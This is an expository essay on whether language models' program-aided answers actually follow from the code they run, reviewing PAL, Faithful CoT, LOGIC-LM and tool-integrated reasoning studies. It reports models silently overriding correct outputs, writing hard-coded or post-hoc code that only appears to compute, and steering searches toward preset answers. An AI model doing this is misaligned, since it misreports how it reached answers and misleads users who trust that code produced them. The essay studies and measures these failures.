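# Are program-aided answers faithful to the program that was run?

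## How a program-aided answer is made and three ways it can be unfaithful

A program-aided answer is an answer to a question for which a language model wrote a program that a computer then ran. A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned in training on a very large body of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Many models do better on hard questions if they first write a chain of thought, which is their working in ordinary language.

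In a chain of thought, a language model predicts digits the same way it predicts words, and it often gets long numbers wrong. An interpreter is ordinary software that carries out a program's instructions exactly, so the model can write a program in a language such as Python and leave the calculation to the interpreter. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested this on school word problems in *PAL* (program-aided language models). Their model solved 72.0 percent of the problems when an interpreter ran its Python, and 23.2 percent when it had to work out the results itself. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach as shifting the intermediate steps from text to code that runs.

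Models have become much better at arithmetic since then, but they still make mistakes. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 14 models averaged 85.3 percent on 300 single-operation problems without any tool. Accuracy is also no longer the only reason to supply an interpreter, since one block of code can replace many separate tool calls. In *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step product tasks, Gemini-3.5-Flash always used code when it could, and Opus 4.8 did so on 99 percent of tasks. Models differ in how often they use code, though. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that on competition mathematics, GPT-OSS-120B ran code on 99.7 percent of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4 percent.

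A reader who knows that a program ran will tend to assume that the answer is the program's result. Sometimes it is not.

### The bakery question

*PAL* opens with a question about a bakery, which serves as the example for nearly everything that follows. The bakers make 200 loaves. They sell 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returns 6 unsold ones. How many loaves do they have left? The right answer is 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74. The chain of thought in the example adds the two sales to get 132, then subtracts both the 132 and the 6 returned loaves from 200 and gets 62. The program stores each of the four numbers in a plainly named variable, such as `loaves_returned`, adds the returned loaves back in its last line, and prints 74.

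Given a question q, the model writes some prose r and a program c. The interpreter E runs the program and returns an output o = E(c), and the reader gets a stated answer a. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the same letters for prose, code and result, and numbers them by turn because many current models write code, run it and read the output several times before they answer. With several turns, o here means the output that the answer should rest on, usually the last one.

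A good deal hangs on who writes a. In the method of Gao and colleagues, the result of the run is the answer, so a = o. In a chat assistant the model normally writes the closing sentence itself, and then

a = M(q, r, c, o),

where M is the model. The output is now one of four things the model has before it. The question is there too, and a model that can do the sum can get from q to a without o.

### Agreement, dependence and coverage

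The simplest property is agreement, which means that a matches o except for formatting. If the output is 74, "There are 74 loaves left" agrees with it. Whether "About 70" agrees is a judgement call that depends on what the question was for. "The bakery sold 74 loaves" misreports the output even though the number matches, because the program counted the loaves that were left.

The simplest failure of agreement is an override, in which the model states an answer that contradicts the program's output. Suppose the model reasons its way to 62, as in the chain of thought above, then runs the correct program, receives 74, and answers 62 anyway. Xu and colleagues report a real case in which the problem was to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code returned 17, which is correct, but the model answered 18, which its own reasoning had produced.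 An override is open if the model mentions the conflict and silent if it doesn't. A reader who never sees the output cannot notice a silent override.

A match between the answer and the program's output does not show that the answer came from the output. Suppose the model has already written in r that 68 are left after the sales and 6 come back, making 74, and then adds a script to confirm it. The program computes 74 and the model states 74, but the model might have given the same answer if the script had printed something else. Post-hoc code like this, written after the model has settled on an answer, is a typical reason that an answer doesn't depend on the output. To test for dependence, an experimenter replaces o with another value o′, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether a follows. If the experimenter replaces 74 with 81, the answer depends on the output if the model replies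 81, but not if it still replies 74.

The experimenter can also change 39 to 49 in the program, run it, and see whether the answer becomes 64. Changing only the output to 81 makes it contradict the program, which the model can still check by reading. The edited program and its output, however, agree with each other and contradict only the question. A model could resist one intervention and go along with the other, so a figure for dependence is hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenter changed.

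*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly why two separate measures are needed. It had 12 models fill in an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, from which the final decision follows by a fixed rule. The first measure, which corresponds to agreement, is the share of cases in which the model's decision matched its own structure. The second, stricter measure also requires the decision to match the structure after the experimenters edit it. On a fact-checking benchmark, the average was about 0.72 on the first measure and about 0.49 on the second. The models applied the rule themselves, without an interpreter, so the size of this gap may not carry over to program outputs. The distinction still applies to them, and it is easy to miss because decisions that fail only the stricter measure match the structure until someone edits it.

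The same problem is easier to see with tools that return images. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied models that can crop and enlarge parts of a picture before answering a question about it. They distinguish three influences on the answer: the question directly, the image the tool returns, and the mere act of calling the tool. They call it "Calling Without Looking" when the returned image has no effect on the answer. One of the models they studied, Thyme, crops by writing code. When the experimenters replaced every crop with a random one from the same picture, Thyme's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 83.2 to 82.2 percent.

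*CASE* (2026), a paper on chains of thought, sets a stricter standard, counting a decision as faithful only if the question influences the answer solely through the visible reasoning. For programs, this would mean that the only path of influence is q → c → o → a. But the paper also notes that if the reasoning alone is forced to determine the answer, the model may write reasoning that simply reveals it. In the bakery example, the equivalent would be a program containing only `print(74)`.

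This program passes both tests described so far. Its output matches the stated answer, 74, and if software shows the output directly to the reader, any change to the output changes the answer. But the program calculates nothing, because 74 is a hard-coded value, a result that the model typed in instead of having the program compute it. The program therefore lacks coverage, which is how much of the reasoning that decides the answer the program itself carries out. Coverage can also be partial. `print(68 + 6)` does the last step, but the subtraction of the sales is done in the prose.

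Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, sorted real programs along these lines. Three models had to turn scheduling tasks, logic puzzles and block-stacking problems into programs that would find the solution, and the prompt told them to leave the solving to the program. In 85 percent of 2,000 attempts the model did at least some of the solving in prose first. Most of the programs then did the search afresh, and of the 1,791 that ran, 163 took something over from the prose:

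- 47 were hard-coded and printed an answer they had not computed.
- 88 were partly fixed, with some decisions from the prose written into the source.
- 28 were steered: they did search, but in an order or with a tie-break that led to the answer the model already had.

A check on outputs cannot distinguish hard-coded programs from programs that compute the answer. All 26 hard-coded programs whose prose answer was correct passed it. The same data show that post-hoc code and poor coverage are different faults, because a program written after a finished prose solution can still compute every step from the original numbers. Such a program has full coverage, whether or not the answer depends on it.

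Even the good bakery program leaves out the step of deciding that returned loaves go back into the count. The model, not the interpreter, performs that step when it writes a plus sign.

### Faithful and correct

The chain of thought that ends in 62 contains no arithmetic error, since 200 − 132 − 6 is 62. Its mistake is subtracting the 6 instead of adding it, which an interpreter would not catch. If the model had written the same subtraction as code, Python would have printed 62 without raising an error. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an interpreter faithfully executes a wrong program, so errors in translating the question go unchecked. Gao and colleagues likewise guarantee the answer only if the program is correct.

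An answer can therefore be faithful but incorrect, or correct but unfaithful. The table compares the bakery versions and adds two in which the program itself is wrong.

| What the model does | Output | Stated answer | Property that fails | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 and reports it | 74 | 74 | none | yes |
| Runs the same program, keeps its earlier 62 | 74 | 62 | agreement | no |
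| Settles on 74 in prose, then runs the program for show | 74 | 74 | dependence | yes |
| Runs `print(74)` | 74 | 74 | coverage | yes |
| Computes 200 − 93 − 39 − 6 and reports it | 62 | 62 | none | no |
| Runs that wrong program, disregards it | 62 | 74 | agreement | yes |

In the last two rows, a benchmark that scores only final answers would penalize the model that honestly reported its program's result and reward the one that discarded its program's result without saying so. The second model did give the reader the right number, but the reader may falsely believe that a program produced it.

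Following the output can also lead to a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues secretly altered what the code executor returned, scaling each number up or down by a factor of at most two and reversing its sign half the time. On average, the 14 models they tested carried the altered value into the final answer in 35.5 percent of cases, and in 33.5 percent of cases on problems they had solved correctly without any tool. These wrong answers agree with the output the model saw and depend on it.

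A run that looks sound can also reach a true conclusion from false premises. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a model translated questions into programs that a solver executed. Asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the system correctly answered "True", but its reasoning listed Afghanistan and India as parts of Pakistan. When a question has only two possible answers, faulty reasoning will often reach the right one.

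### Faithful to what

The word "faithful" has two uses in this literature, which Lyu and colleagues distinguish in a footnote. Researchers who work on generated text ask whether a summary or translation is faithful to its source, which they can check directly. In research on how models work, the question is whether an explanation is faithful to the process inside the model that produced the answer, and that process is usually unknown.

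The first use of "faithful" concerns whether the stated answer agrees with the program's output. Anyone with the log can check this by comparing 74 with the stated answer, without a theory of the model. The second use concerns whether the program explains how the model came to its answer. In Lyu and colleagues' method, the program is a faithful account of the last stage, because the solver derives the answer from it, but they call the earlier stage, in which the model turns the question into a program, "still opaque". The bakery program, for example, doesn't record why the model chose a plus sign.

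Dependence falls somewhere between the two. Changing the program's output tests the process without examining the network's internals, but gives evidence about only one route to the answer. A reader can judge coverage partly from the program, since `print(74)` clearly just prints a fixed answer. Partly fixed and steered programs are harder to spot without the prose that came before them, which is often unavailable. Amonkar and colleagues had to leave out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because their makers return at most a summary of the reasoning.

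People who build and study these systems disagree about how much running a program justifies trusting the answer. Some think the program's output should be the answer, because execution is the only step that anyone can repeat and check. Others think the model should be free to overrule the program, because it may have written the program badly. Still others think a successful run is weak evidence of how the answer came about, because the model may have had the answer before it wrote any code.

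## The case for making the program's output the answer

The researchers who first made this case, in 2022 and 2023, worked with models that could often set a problem up correctly and then get the arithmetic wrong. Gao and colleagues argued that a language model should break a question into steps, which it does well, and leave the computation to an interpreter. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, made much the same argument shortly afterwards and illustrated it with a calculation. If a model gets each addition right 90 percent of the time, it gets 50 additions in a row right with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about half a percent, while a Python loop of a few lines does all 50 correctly.

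If the interpreter is that much more reliable, there is no reason to let the model restate the result, so the program's output becomes the answer. Gao's and Chen's groups did this mostly to score higher. Lyu and colleagues wanted an explanation that a reader could trust, and they describe their own work as driven by interpretability and the other two methods as driven by performance.

### Leaving the answer out of the prompt

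PAL involves no training. It uses few-shot prompting, which puts a handful of worked examples before the new question so that the model continues the pattern. Chain-of-thought examples usually contain a question, some reasoning and an answer, but Gao and colleagues left out the answers and paired each question with a program. One question says that Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and asks how much money she has left. The example program stores 23, 5 and 3 in plainly named variables, multiplies the number of bagels by their price, subtracts the product from the starting money, and puts the result in a variable called `answer`. The program doesn't contain the result, 8. After several such examples, the model reads the new question, writes a similar program and stops. Python then runs the program once, and the final value of `answer` is used as the answer. The model writes any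 remarks in ordinary language as comments, which Python skips. Gao and colleagues mention that one could also run the code piece by piece and feed each result back to the model before it writes the next piece. For simplicity they ran everything once, at the end, so the model never saw a result.

They also tested whether the gain came from the interpreter or just from reasoning in code. They put the answers back into the examples, so that the model wrote a program and then had to supply its result too. All the ablations in this section (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes) used code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex model for writing code. On GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, the model solved 72.0 percent with the interpreter and 23.2 percent without it, the figures given earlier. It solved 19.7 percent when it answered directly and 65.6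 percent with an ordinary chain of thought.

The drop to 23.2 percent overstates what the interpreter added on these problems. In the modified examples the answer comes directly after the code, so the model had to work through the whole program without writing down intermediate results. A chain of thought let it write them down. The 6.4-point difference between 65.6 and 72.0 percent is therefore a better estimate.

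PAL's advantage over chain of thought was much greater on larger numbers. Gao and colleagues built a harder version of GSM8K by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain of thought's accuracy fell to 23.1 percent, while PAL still solved 61.2 percent. They compared 25 chains of thought across the two versions and found nearly identical wording in 16, which suggests that the model still set those problems up the same way but got the arithmetic wrong.

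The answer key for the harder set is biased towards PAL. For the 71 percent of questions that PAL had solved in their original form, the team got the new correct answer by changing the number in PAL's program and rerunning it. If a program had reached the original answer by luck, its mistake would have ended up in the key. The team acknowledged this risk, read 25 of the programs and found no such case. This bias can hardly explain a gap of 38 points.

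Chen and colleagues got almost the same score on GSM8K, 71.6 percent. Their largest gains were on questions about company accounts, where the numbers run into the millions. On one such set, FinQA, programs scored 64.5 percent and chain of thought scored 40.4. They also encountered an early form of the coverage problem. When they asked for a program without giving any examples, the model sometimes wrote its reasoning as comments, leaving little for the code to do. To counter this, they made the model slightly less likely to produce the `#` character, which opens a comment in Python.

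### Code as the explanation

Lyu and colleagues began with the problem that a model's chain of thought may have nothing to do with its answer. In one of their examples, the model reasons that a hummingbird weighs much more than a pea, then gives the opposite answer. They worried that legal practitioners might rely on a convincing explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also noted that a user who corrects a faulty chain of thought and asks the model to finish again may still get the wrong answer, because the answer doesn't have to follow from the corrected text.

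Faithful CoT (chain of thought) has two stages. In the first, Translation, the model turns the question into comments interleaved with code. The comments split the question into numbered subquestions. Each comes with a list of the earlier subquestions it depends on and its support, either a phrase from the question or outside knowledge. For the bakery question, the first subquestion would be how many loaves the bakers started with, supported by the phrase "baked 200 loaves", and the code below it would set a variable to 200. The last would be how many loaves are left, and its code would combine the earlier variables.

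In the second stage, Problem Solving, a deterministic solver runs the code and returns the answer, so the same code always gives the same result. Besides Python, Lyu and colleagues used Datalog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules, for some questions that need several facts. For requests to a household robot, they used a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal.

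They also wrote a small engine for family relationships, which works out the answer from facts the model records. In one story, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, and Dorothy's son Vincent turns up soon after. The question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The model records that Vincent is Dorothy's son and that Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. The engine has a rule that the son of a daughter is a grandson, so it returns "grandson" without the model having to write the answer.

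Lyu and colleagues repeated the test of removing the solver and letting the model predict the answer after writing the code. Accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K, 22.9 on questions about dates and 19.4 on the family stories, but rose by 2.9 on the robot requests. (The full results in their appendix imply slightly different changes for the last three, with losses of 23.7 and 18.0 and a gain of 1.0.) The exception makes sense because each action in a robot plan corresponds directly to a step the model has already written, which leaves the solver little to do, whereas a number or a family relationship only emerges once every step has run.

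These ablations are also indirect evidence that the model did not write the code to justify an answer it already had. If it had the right answer before writing the program, it should have been able to state that answer without the solver. On GSM8K it mostly couldn't, and without any reasoning it solved only about a fifth of the problems. So for most of the questions that PAL and Faithful CoT got right, the answer probably did not exist until the program ran. This inference holds for code-davinci-002 on problems it could not solve without written reasoning. It doesn't carry over to current models, many of which solve school word problems without any tool. The ablations are also hard to repeat, because OpenAI discontinued code-davinci-002 in March 2023.

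### What the guarantee covers

In the earlier notation, both methods set a = E(c), so the answer automatically agrees with the program's output and depends on it. Lyu and colleagues say the chain is guaranteed to be a faithful explanation because the answer is the result of running it.

The faithfulness claim covers the running of the program but not the model's writing of it, and its proponents consider it an open question whether that step can be made interpretable.

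The equation leaves two further gaps. One is coverage, since `print(74)` satisfies it too, as does a program built on facts and judgements that the model typed in from memory, the subject of a later section. The other concerns the comments. Lyu and colleagues wrote them partly for people who can't read code, but the solver ignores them, and so the guarantee does not extend to them. In their main experiments nothing forced the comments and the code to match. They later tested three rules on the word problems:

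- no subquestion may depend on itself, directly or in a circle;
- the code may not use a variable that its comment doesn't mention;
- the code must use every variable that its comment does mention.

Between 1.0 and 8.9 percent of the chains, depending on the dataset, broke at least one rule, so a reader who follows only the English can get a slightly wrong idea of what the program did. Enforcing all three rules lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.0 points.

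Variable names raise the same difficulty in PAL. Python ignores what a variable's name means, so a variable named `loaves_returned` could hold the number of loaves sold. But when Gao and colleagues replaced descriptive names with single letters in the example programs, the model's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 71.8 to 59.0 percent, and adding explanatory comments raised it to 69.0. Good names help the model write a correct program, but they don't prove that the program is correct.

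A faithful answer can still be wrong, as the bakery example showed. To see where such errors come from, Chen and colleagues went through 198 wrong answers to numerical questions about financial reports. In 47 percent the model had put the wrong values into the variables, in 33 percent the logic was wrong, and in 15 percent both were. (In the rest they thought the answer was right after all.)

The defence of the view is that readers can find such errors and that fixing them corrects the answer. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, Martin loses 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gains 1.75 if he eats donuts, and the model has to find the difference in his weight after five weeks. Its program subtracts the loss from the gain and gets 2.5 pounds. It should have added them, because they go in opposite directions, which gives 15. A reader can spot the minus sign, change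 it and run the program again to get the right answer. A reader can also spot a mistake in a chain of thought, but the model may not change its answer when the mistake is corrected. Lyu and colleagues found that in 49 of 100 GSM8K errors the cause was a wrong subquestion in plain English, which they think even a user who can't program could often repair.

### The price on questions about facts

Faithful CoT beat chain of thought on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", require the model to work out which facts matter and recall them. The table gives the scores for six datasets. Its last column comes from a separate study in which people judged the reasoning behind correct answers.

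| Dataset | Chain of thought | Faithful CoT | Right answers with fully correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 63.3% | 72.3% | 92.0% (all word problems) |
| SayCan (robot requests) | 86.4% | 89.3% | 94.0% |
| Date Understanding | 59.9% | 81.6% | 87.9% |
| CLUTRR (family stories) | 48.5% | 58.9% | 88.0% |
| Sports Understanding | 98.6% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| StrategyQA | 72.5% | 63.0% | 66.7% |

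On StrategyQA, the model scored slightly higher when it answered without reasoning first (63.9 percent) than when it wrote a program. Programs fell further behind chain of thought when the most common answer from 40 attempts per question was used, scoring 65.2 percent against 79.8 percent.

Lyu and colleagues examined 70 questions that chain of thought got right and their method got wrong. In 29 percent, the model had written invalid Datalog, a language it had seen little of in training. In another 24 percent, it had produced an endless series of subquestions. Asked whether potatoes are native to Europe, it placed their origin in the Andes, which was enough to answer the question, but then continued to the Western Hemisphere, the Solar System and the Multiverse.

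The authors expected more training on Datalog to help, which is plausible for the syntax errors. They also suspected that many of these questions are hard because of the facts they require, which a solver can't retrieve. Chen and colleagues had guessed as much when they wrote that programs were probably not the best option for StrategyQA. The second explanation matters more for the view as a whole, since a model that wrote better programs would still have to get its facts from somewhere.

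The human ratings support the same conclusion. Lyu and colleagues had at least three people judge each of 100 chains from every kind of task, all ending in a correct answer. The raters had to have experience in the relevant programming language, with Scala standing in for Datalog. Lyu and colleagues rated the chains for the robot requests themselves. On StrategyQA, the raters found only two thirds of about 33 chains fully correct, and they agreed with each other less than on any other task. But when Lyu and colleagues rechecked the chains that raters had faulted, they overturned only 8.3 percent of the verdicts on StrategyQA, compared with 41.7 percent on dates and all of them on the family stories, where ambiguities in the data had confused the raters.

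So about three in ten of the correct StrategyQA answers in that sample came from a faulty program. A reader who saw only the answers and was told that code had produced them could not have known which ones those were.

### How the model gets back into the last step

Some questions don't end in a number that a program can simply return. One question in AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, asks at what time two trains will meet. The program that Chen and colleagues show returns 2.05, the number of hours after 11 a.m., but the options are clock times. In their method, the model has to convert 2.05 hours to about two hours and three minutes, add that to 11 a.m. and choose an option.

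If the program returns a bare value, that value is the answer. If it returns a value with a label, the software adds a line to the question that begins "according to the program" and gives the label and the value, then prompts the model again. The model's response is the stated answer. Chen and colleagues needed this second prompt only for AQuA. On their other seven datasets, the program's output is the answer.

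Faithful CoT has the same exception. Lyu and colleagues explain in an appendix that, for AQuA, the model receives a second prompt with the question, the options and the program's result, but not the program, and picks the closest option. On this dataset, then, a = M(q, o) instead of E(c). A model that could solve the algebra by itself could choose an option without using the result, so the guarantee covers the number but not the letter that the reader gets.

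A year after PAL, *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) made the exception part of its design. The model translates a logic puzzle into a formal language, a solver works on the translation, and a "result interpreter" turns the solver's output into an answer in ordinary language. The model does less of the reasoning than in PAL, because it writes down only the facts and rules, not a procedure, and the solver works out how to reach a conclusion.

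The last stage can give a language model some control over the answer again, because Pan and colleagues allow the result interpreter to be either a set of fixed rules or a language model. Rules are enough for a simple verdict, such as mapping "entailment" to "true". But if a solver returns `{convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3}`, the interpreter must map 1 to "oldest" to report that the convertible is the oldest. A language model doing this can get the order backwards, or answer from its own reading of the puzzle. Narration, the step in which a model turns an output into the sentence the reader sees, therefore makes an override possible again. Pan and colleagues describe only fixed rules for the paper's five benchmarks, so the scores don't show how often a narrating model makes mistakes.

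Their fallback probably made more difference to the results. When the solver couldn't run the translation, the system answered by chain of thought. This was rare on most of the benchmarks with GPT-4, but on questions from the American law school admission test, only 32.6 percent of GPT-4's translations ran. Of those, 60.0 percent gave the right answer, which accounts for about 19.6 points of the system's overall score of 43.0 percent. The other 23.4 points, more than half of the correct answers, must have come from chain of thought without the solver, although the system was built for "faithful logical reasoning."

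Running the solver every time did not guarantee correct answers either. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial deduction puzzles, all of GPT-4's translations ran, but the system scored 83.2 percent, compared with 98.8 percent for chain of thought. Pan and colleagues also let the model repair broken translations using the solver's error messages. On one benchmark, this raised the share that ran from 79.9 to 85.8 percent, while the accuracy of those that ran slipped from 80.4 to 79.9 percent. The error messages identify malformed formulas, but not well-formed ones that misdescribe the puzzle.

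Pan and colleagues call the reasoning faithful as long as the translation is correct, whereas Lyu and colleagues count an answer as faithful to its program even when the program is wrong. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 had to encode that the golfer Dan finished above Eve, with 1 standing for first place. It wrote `Dan > Eve`, which puts Dan behind her. The solver's conclusion follows from that line, so it is faithful by Lyu's definition but not by Pan's. Readers need to know which definition is meant when such a system is described as "faithful".

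Later surveys describe the same trade-off. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) credits solver-based methods with deterministic outputs that people can verify, which is useful where reliability matters. It also lists their weaknesses, chiefly that a small error in translating the problem can ruin the result. Another weakness is that a solver uses only the information it is given. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example. If a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*, does Harry gain knowledge? A person would say yes, but the solver returns "uncertain" because the translation left out that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book. The solver's strictness makes its output trustworthy but also makes it useless in this case, so a designer might want a language model to review the output.

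### What current systems do instead

Current systems routinely give the model that second look, and allow more. The usual method is tool-integrated reasoning, in which the model alternates between writing prose, writing code and reading the execution results, then writes the answer itself. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* describes a typical version. At each turn the model adds either prose or code to a running record. If it adds code, an isolated interpreter runs it and appends the result, such as a printed number or an error message. Variables persist between turns, so the model can build on earlier results. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or runs out of turns. This is the piece-by-piece execution that Gao and colleagues mentioned and set aside.

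Commercial products follow the same pattern. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models can run Python and learn from the results "until it arrives at a final output". That final output is the model's text, and the interpreter's output is one of the model's inputs, as in the formula a = M(q, r, c, o).

Letting the model write the final answer helps in cases that the older designs handled badly. The model can convert 2.05 hours into a clock time, notice that a program has crashed, or take into account that Harry is a person. Models that work this way also perform very well. The larger of the two trained in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* solved 99.2 percent of the problems from the 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. But nothing in the design makes the answer match the program's output, and Xu and colleagues found that prose and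 tool results contradicted each other in 40 to 60 percent of the wrong answers they audited. Some later designs again make the output the answer by controlling what can reach the reader, but ordinary tool-integrated reasoning leaves the choice to the model.

Training doesn't tie the answer to the program's output either, at least in this recipe. The model practises on hard problems and gets a reward when its final answer is correct, whether or not that answer came from the code. The researchers gave no reward for using the interpreter because they feared that the model would learn to make pointless calls to collect it.

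## The case for letting the model overrule the program

In the bakery example, the program ran without error but answered the wrong question, so a system that simply returned its output would give 62 loaves instead of 74. A model that reads the output before answering might correct this by adding the returned loaves back into the count. However, it can also reject an output that was right.

### A reward for the final answer only

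Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, write the loop as a record that grows. If h is the record so far and t numbers the turns, then

cₜ = M(q, hₜ)

oₜ = E(cₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + cₜ + oₜ.

The plus signs mean that software appends the program and its output to the record, along with any prose. The model writes the final answer from the whole record, so a = M(q, h). For the bakery, the record might hold a first program, its output of 62, a sentence about the returned loaves, a second program and its output of 74. The loop doesn't give the last output more weight than the sentence about the loaves.

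Models learn to work this way mostly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, software scores the attempts, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, on 38,000 problems. An attempt scored 1 if its final answer was correct and −1 otherwise. The model could call the interpreter twice per problem at first and four times by the end. It could read the interpreter's outputs, but the researchers left them out of the update so that it would not learn to imitate them. The score included no bonus for using code, yet the share of attempts that contained code rose from over 85 percent to nearly 100 percent.

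This reward gives 1 for reporting a correct output or rejecting a wrong one, and −1 for reporting a wrong output or rejecting a correct one. Suppose the output and the model's own result conflict, and the output is right with probability p and the model's result with probability s. The average reward is then 2p − 1 for following the output and 2s − 1 for overriding it, so training favours the override whenever s is larger than p. That is the right policy if only accuracy matters, but the reward gives no credit for agreeing with the output in itself or for explaining an override to the reader.

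A designer could add a bonus for agreement between the answer and the program's output, but such bonuses are awkward to add. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tried rewarding a model for writing code early in its solution. Their method samples eight attempts per problem and scores each one relative to the group. When all eight are correct, the reward for correctness cancels out and only the bonus separates them, so about half count as failures because their code came later than average. Training collapsed as a result. Lin and Xu got earlier code by instead adding a small, capped adjustment after the comparison, which could never turn a correct attempt into a failure. A designer could reward agreement the same way, but this would also reward the model for repeating wrong outputs.

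### Uses of code that do not produce the answer

Using the program's output as the answer assumes that the program was written to produce the answer. Lin and Xu read the solutions of a model they had trained, based on Qwen3-8B, and found that this was only sometimes true.

The simplest use of code was to hand over a long calculation once the method was clear, much as PAL does. In other solutions, the model first reduced the problem to one a computer could search. For example, it turned a geometry problem into an equation, then wrote a program to check every pair of whole numbers for which the equation might have a solution. The model also used code to test guesses. In one solution, it found a candidate value, √3, from a simple case and tested it numerically on other cases. When the tests supported the guess, it started writing an algebraic proof. The output here was evidence for a conjecture,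 and no single printout could have been used as the answer.

Lin and Xu chose these examples by reading, and they do not report how common each use was. Before the adjusted training, the model tended to do most of its reasoning in prose and call the interpreter late, using it as a calculator. After it, the first call came about 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) into the solution instead of about 4,000, and the average number of rounds of code rose from 1.3 to 3.3. The extra experimenting did not change accuracy on the 2025 AIME.

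The loop as a whole did seem to help. Lin and Xu gave the model 256 tries at each of 512 very hard competition problems. Of these problems, 15.4 percent were solved only by the model with the interpreter, and 1.8 percent only by the text-only model. The model with the interpreter led by about 9 points even on the problems least suited to code. Some of the advantage may come from training, since the text-only model in this comparison was plain Qwen3-8B.

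### Programs that run and are wrong

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* describes a program that hid a mistake. Qwen3-30B-Thinking had to count arrangements using Burnside's lemma, which averages over symmetries and must give a whole number. Its working in prose gave 2420/32, or 75.625, so it clearly contained an error. The model then wrote one program with the same flawed assumptions typed in. The program rounded the result down to 75, and the model gave that as its answer. A model that the same researchers had trained to run small pieces of code throughout its reasoning found the correct answer, 88.

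The stated answer, 75, agreed with the output perfectly. The fraction was the useful evidence, and it was in the prose.

Bai and colleagues looked for this pattern in 960 responses from their trained model, 16 for each of 60 AIME problems, and checked whether the code in each had run. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their percentages.

| | Share of the 345 correct responses | Share of the 615 wrong responses | Responses | Correct |
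|---|---|---|---|---|
| All code ran | 60.6% | 36.0% | about 430 | 49% |
| Some code failed | 39.4% | 64.0% | about 530 | 26% |

Responses whose code always ran without errors were more likely to be correct, but about half of them were still wrong. Bai and colleagues read individual cases and concluded that the model tends to accept a result from working code without checking further, which can end its reasoning too early. They attribute the whole 36.0 percent to flawed code that misled the model, but the figure covers every wrong answer whose code ran, whatever caused the mistake.

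The same data give a better reason to let the model write the answer. In 34.5 percent of the correct responses, the final program did not run successfully, so a system that returned the last program's output would have had nothing to return. Crashes can even help, because an error message makes the model recheck its code.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) also found that models notice explicit errors more often than plausible wrong results. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files or booking travel. In tampered trials, one tool call returned either an error or a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an explicit error and 58.8 percent of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials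 without tampering, so the 58.8 percent overstates how well they spotted wrong values.

A model that relies on code may also reason less. *From Proof to Program (2025)* describes models that wrote out the required steps when they had no interpreter, but ran repeated numerical checks on the same problems when they had a working one. With the interpreter, their final answers improved by up to 19.3 points, but their reasoning became shallower. This matters for whether a model should overrule the program, because it needs some reasoning of its own to tell that an output is wrong.

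### When the interpreter returns a wrong number

Tools can go wrong as well as programs. In *Tools Fail* (2024), models given a broken calculator often accepted its wrong results. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues ran a much larger test of this kind, covering web search, summaries written by a second model, and a code executor.

The code executor test used the 300 problems mentioned earlier, 50 each of addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers, with answers to three decimal places. In the main condition, the size of the output changed by roughly 10 percent or less for half of the problems, so 74 might become 81 or −81. The factor was fixed for each problem, so running the program again gave the same wrong number, but printing a 1 would have revealed the factor.

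If the program's output were automatically the answer, every one of these answers would have been wrong. The 14 models, which wrote their own answers, passed on the altered number in 35.5 percent of cases, as reported earlier, and in 24.5 percent when the alteration changed its size by a factor of 2 to 101. So letting the models reject an output kept the altered number from the reader in most cases, though they didn't always find the right one.

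The averages conceal large differences:

- **Sign.** Models passed on 56.3 percent of altered numbers that kept their sign and 14.7 percent of those with the sign reversed.
- **Operation.** The rate was 13.0 percent for addition and 57.1 percent for logarithms, which are much harder to check mentally.
- **Model.** Muse-Glimmer-30B passed on 4.9 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 60.4 percent, although both solved about 93 percent of the problems without a tool.

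The rate was almost as high on problems that a model solved without a tool in at least two of three attempts. Yang and colleagues call this second figure the "override rate", meaning that the tool overrides the model, whereas the definition given earlier has the model overriding the program.

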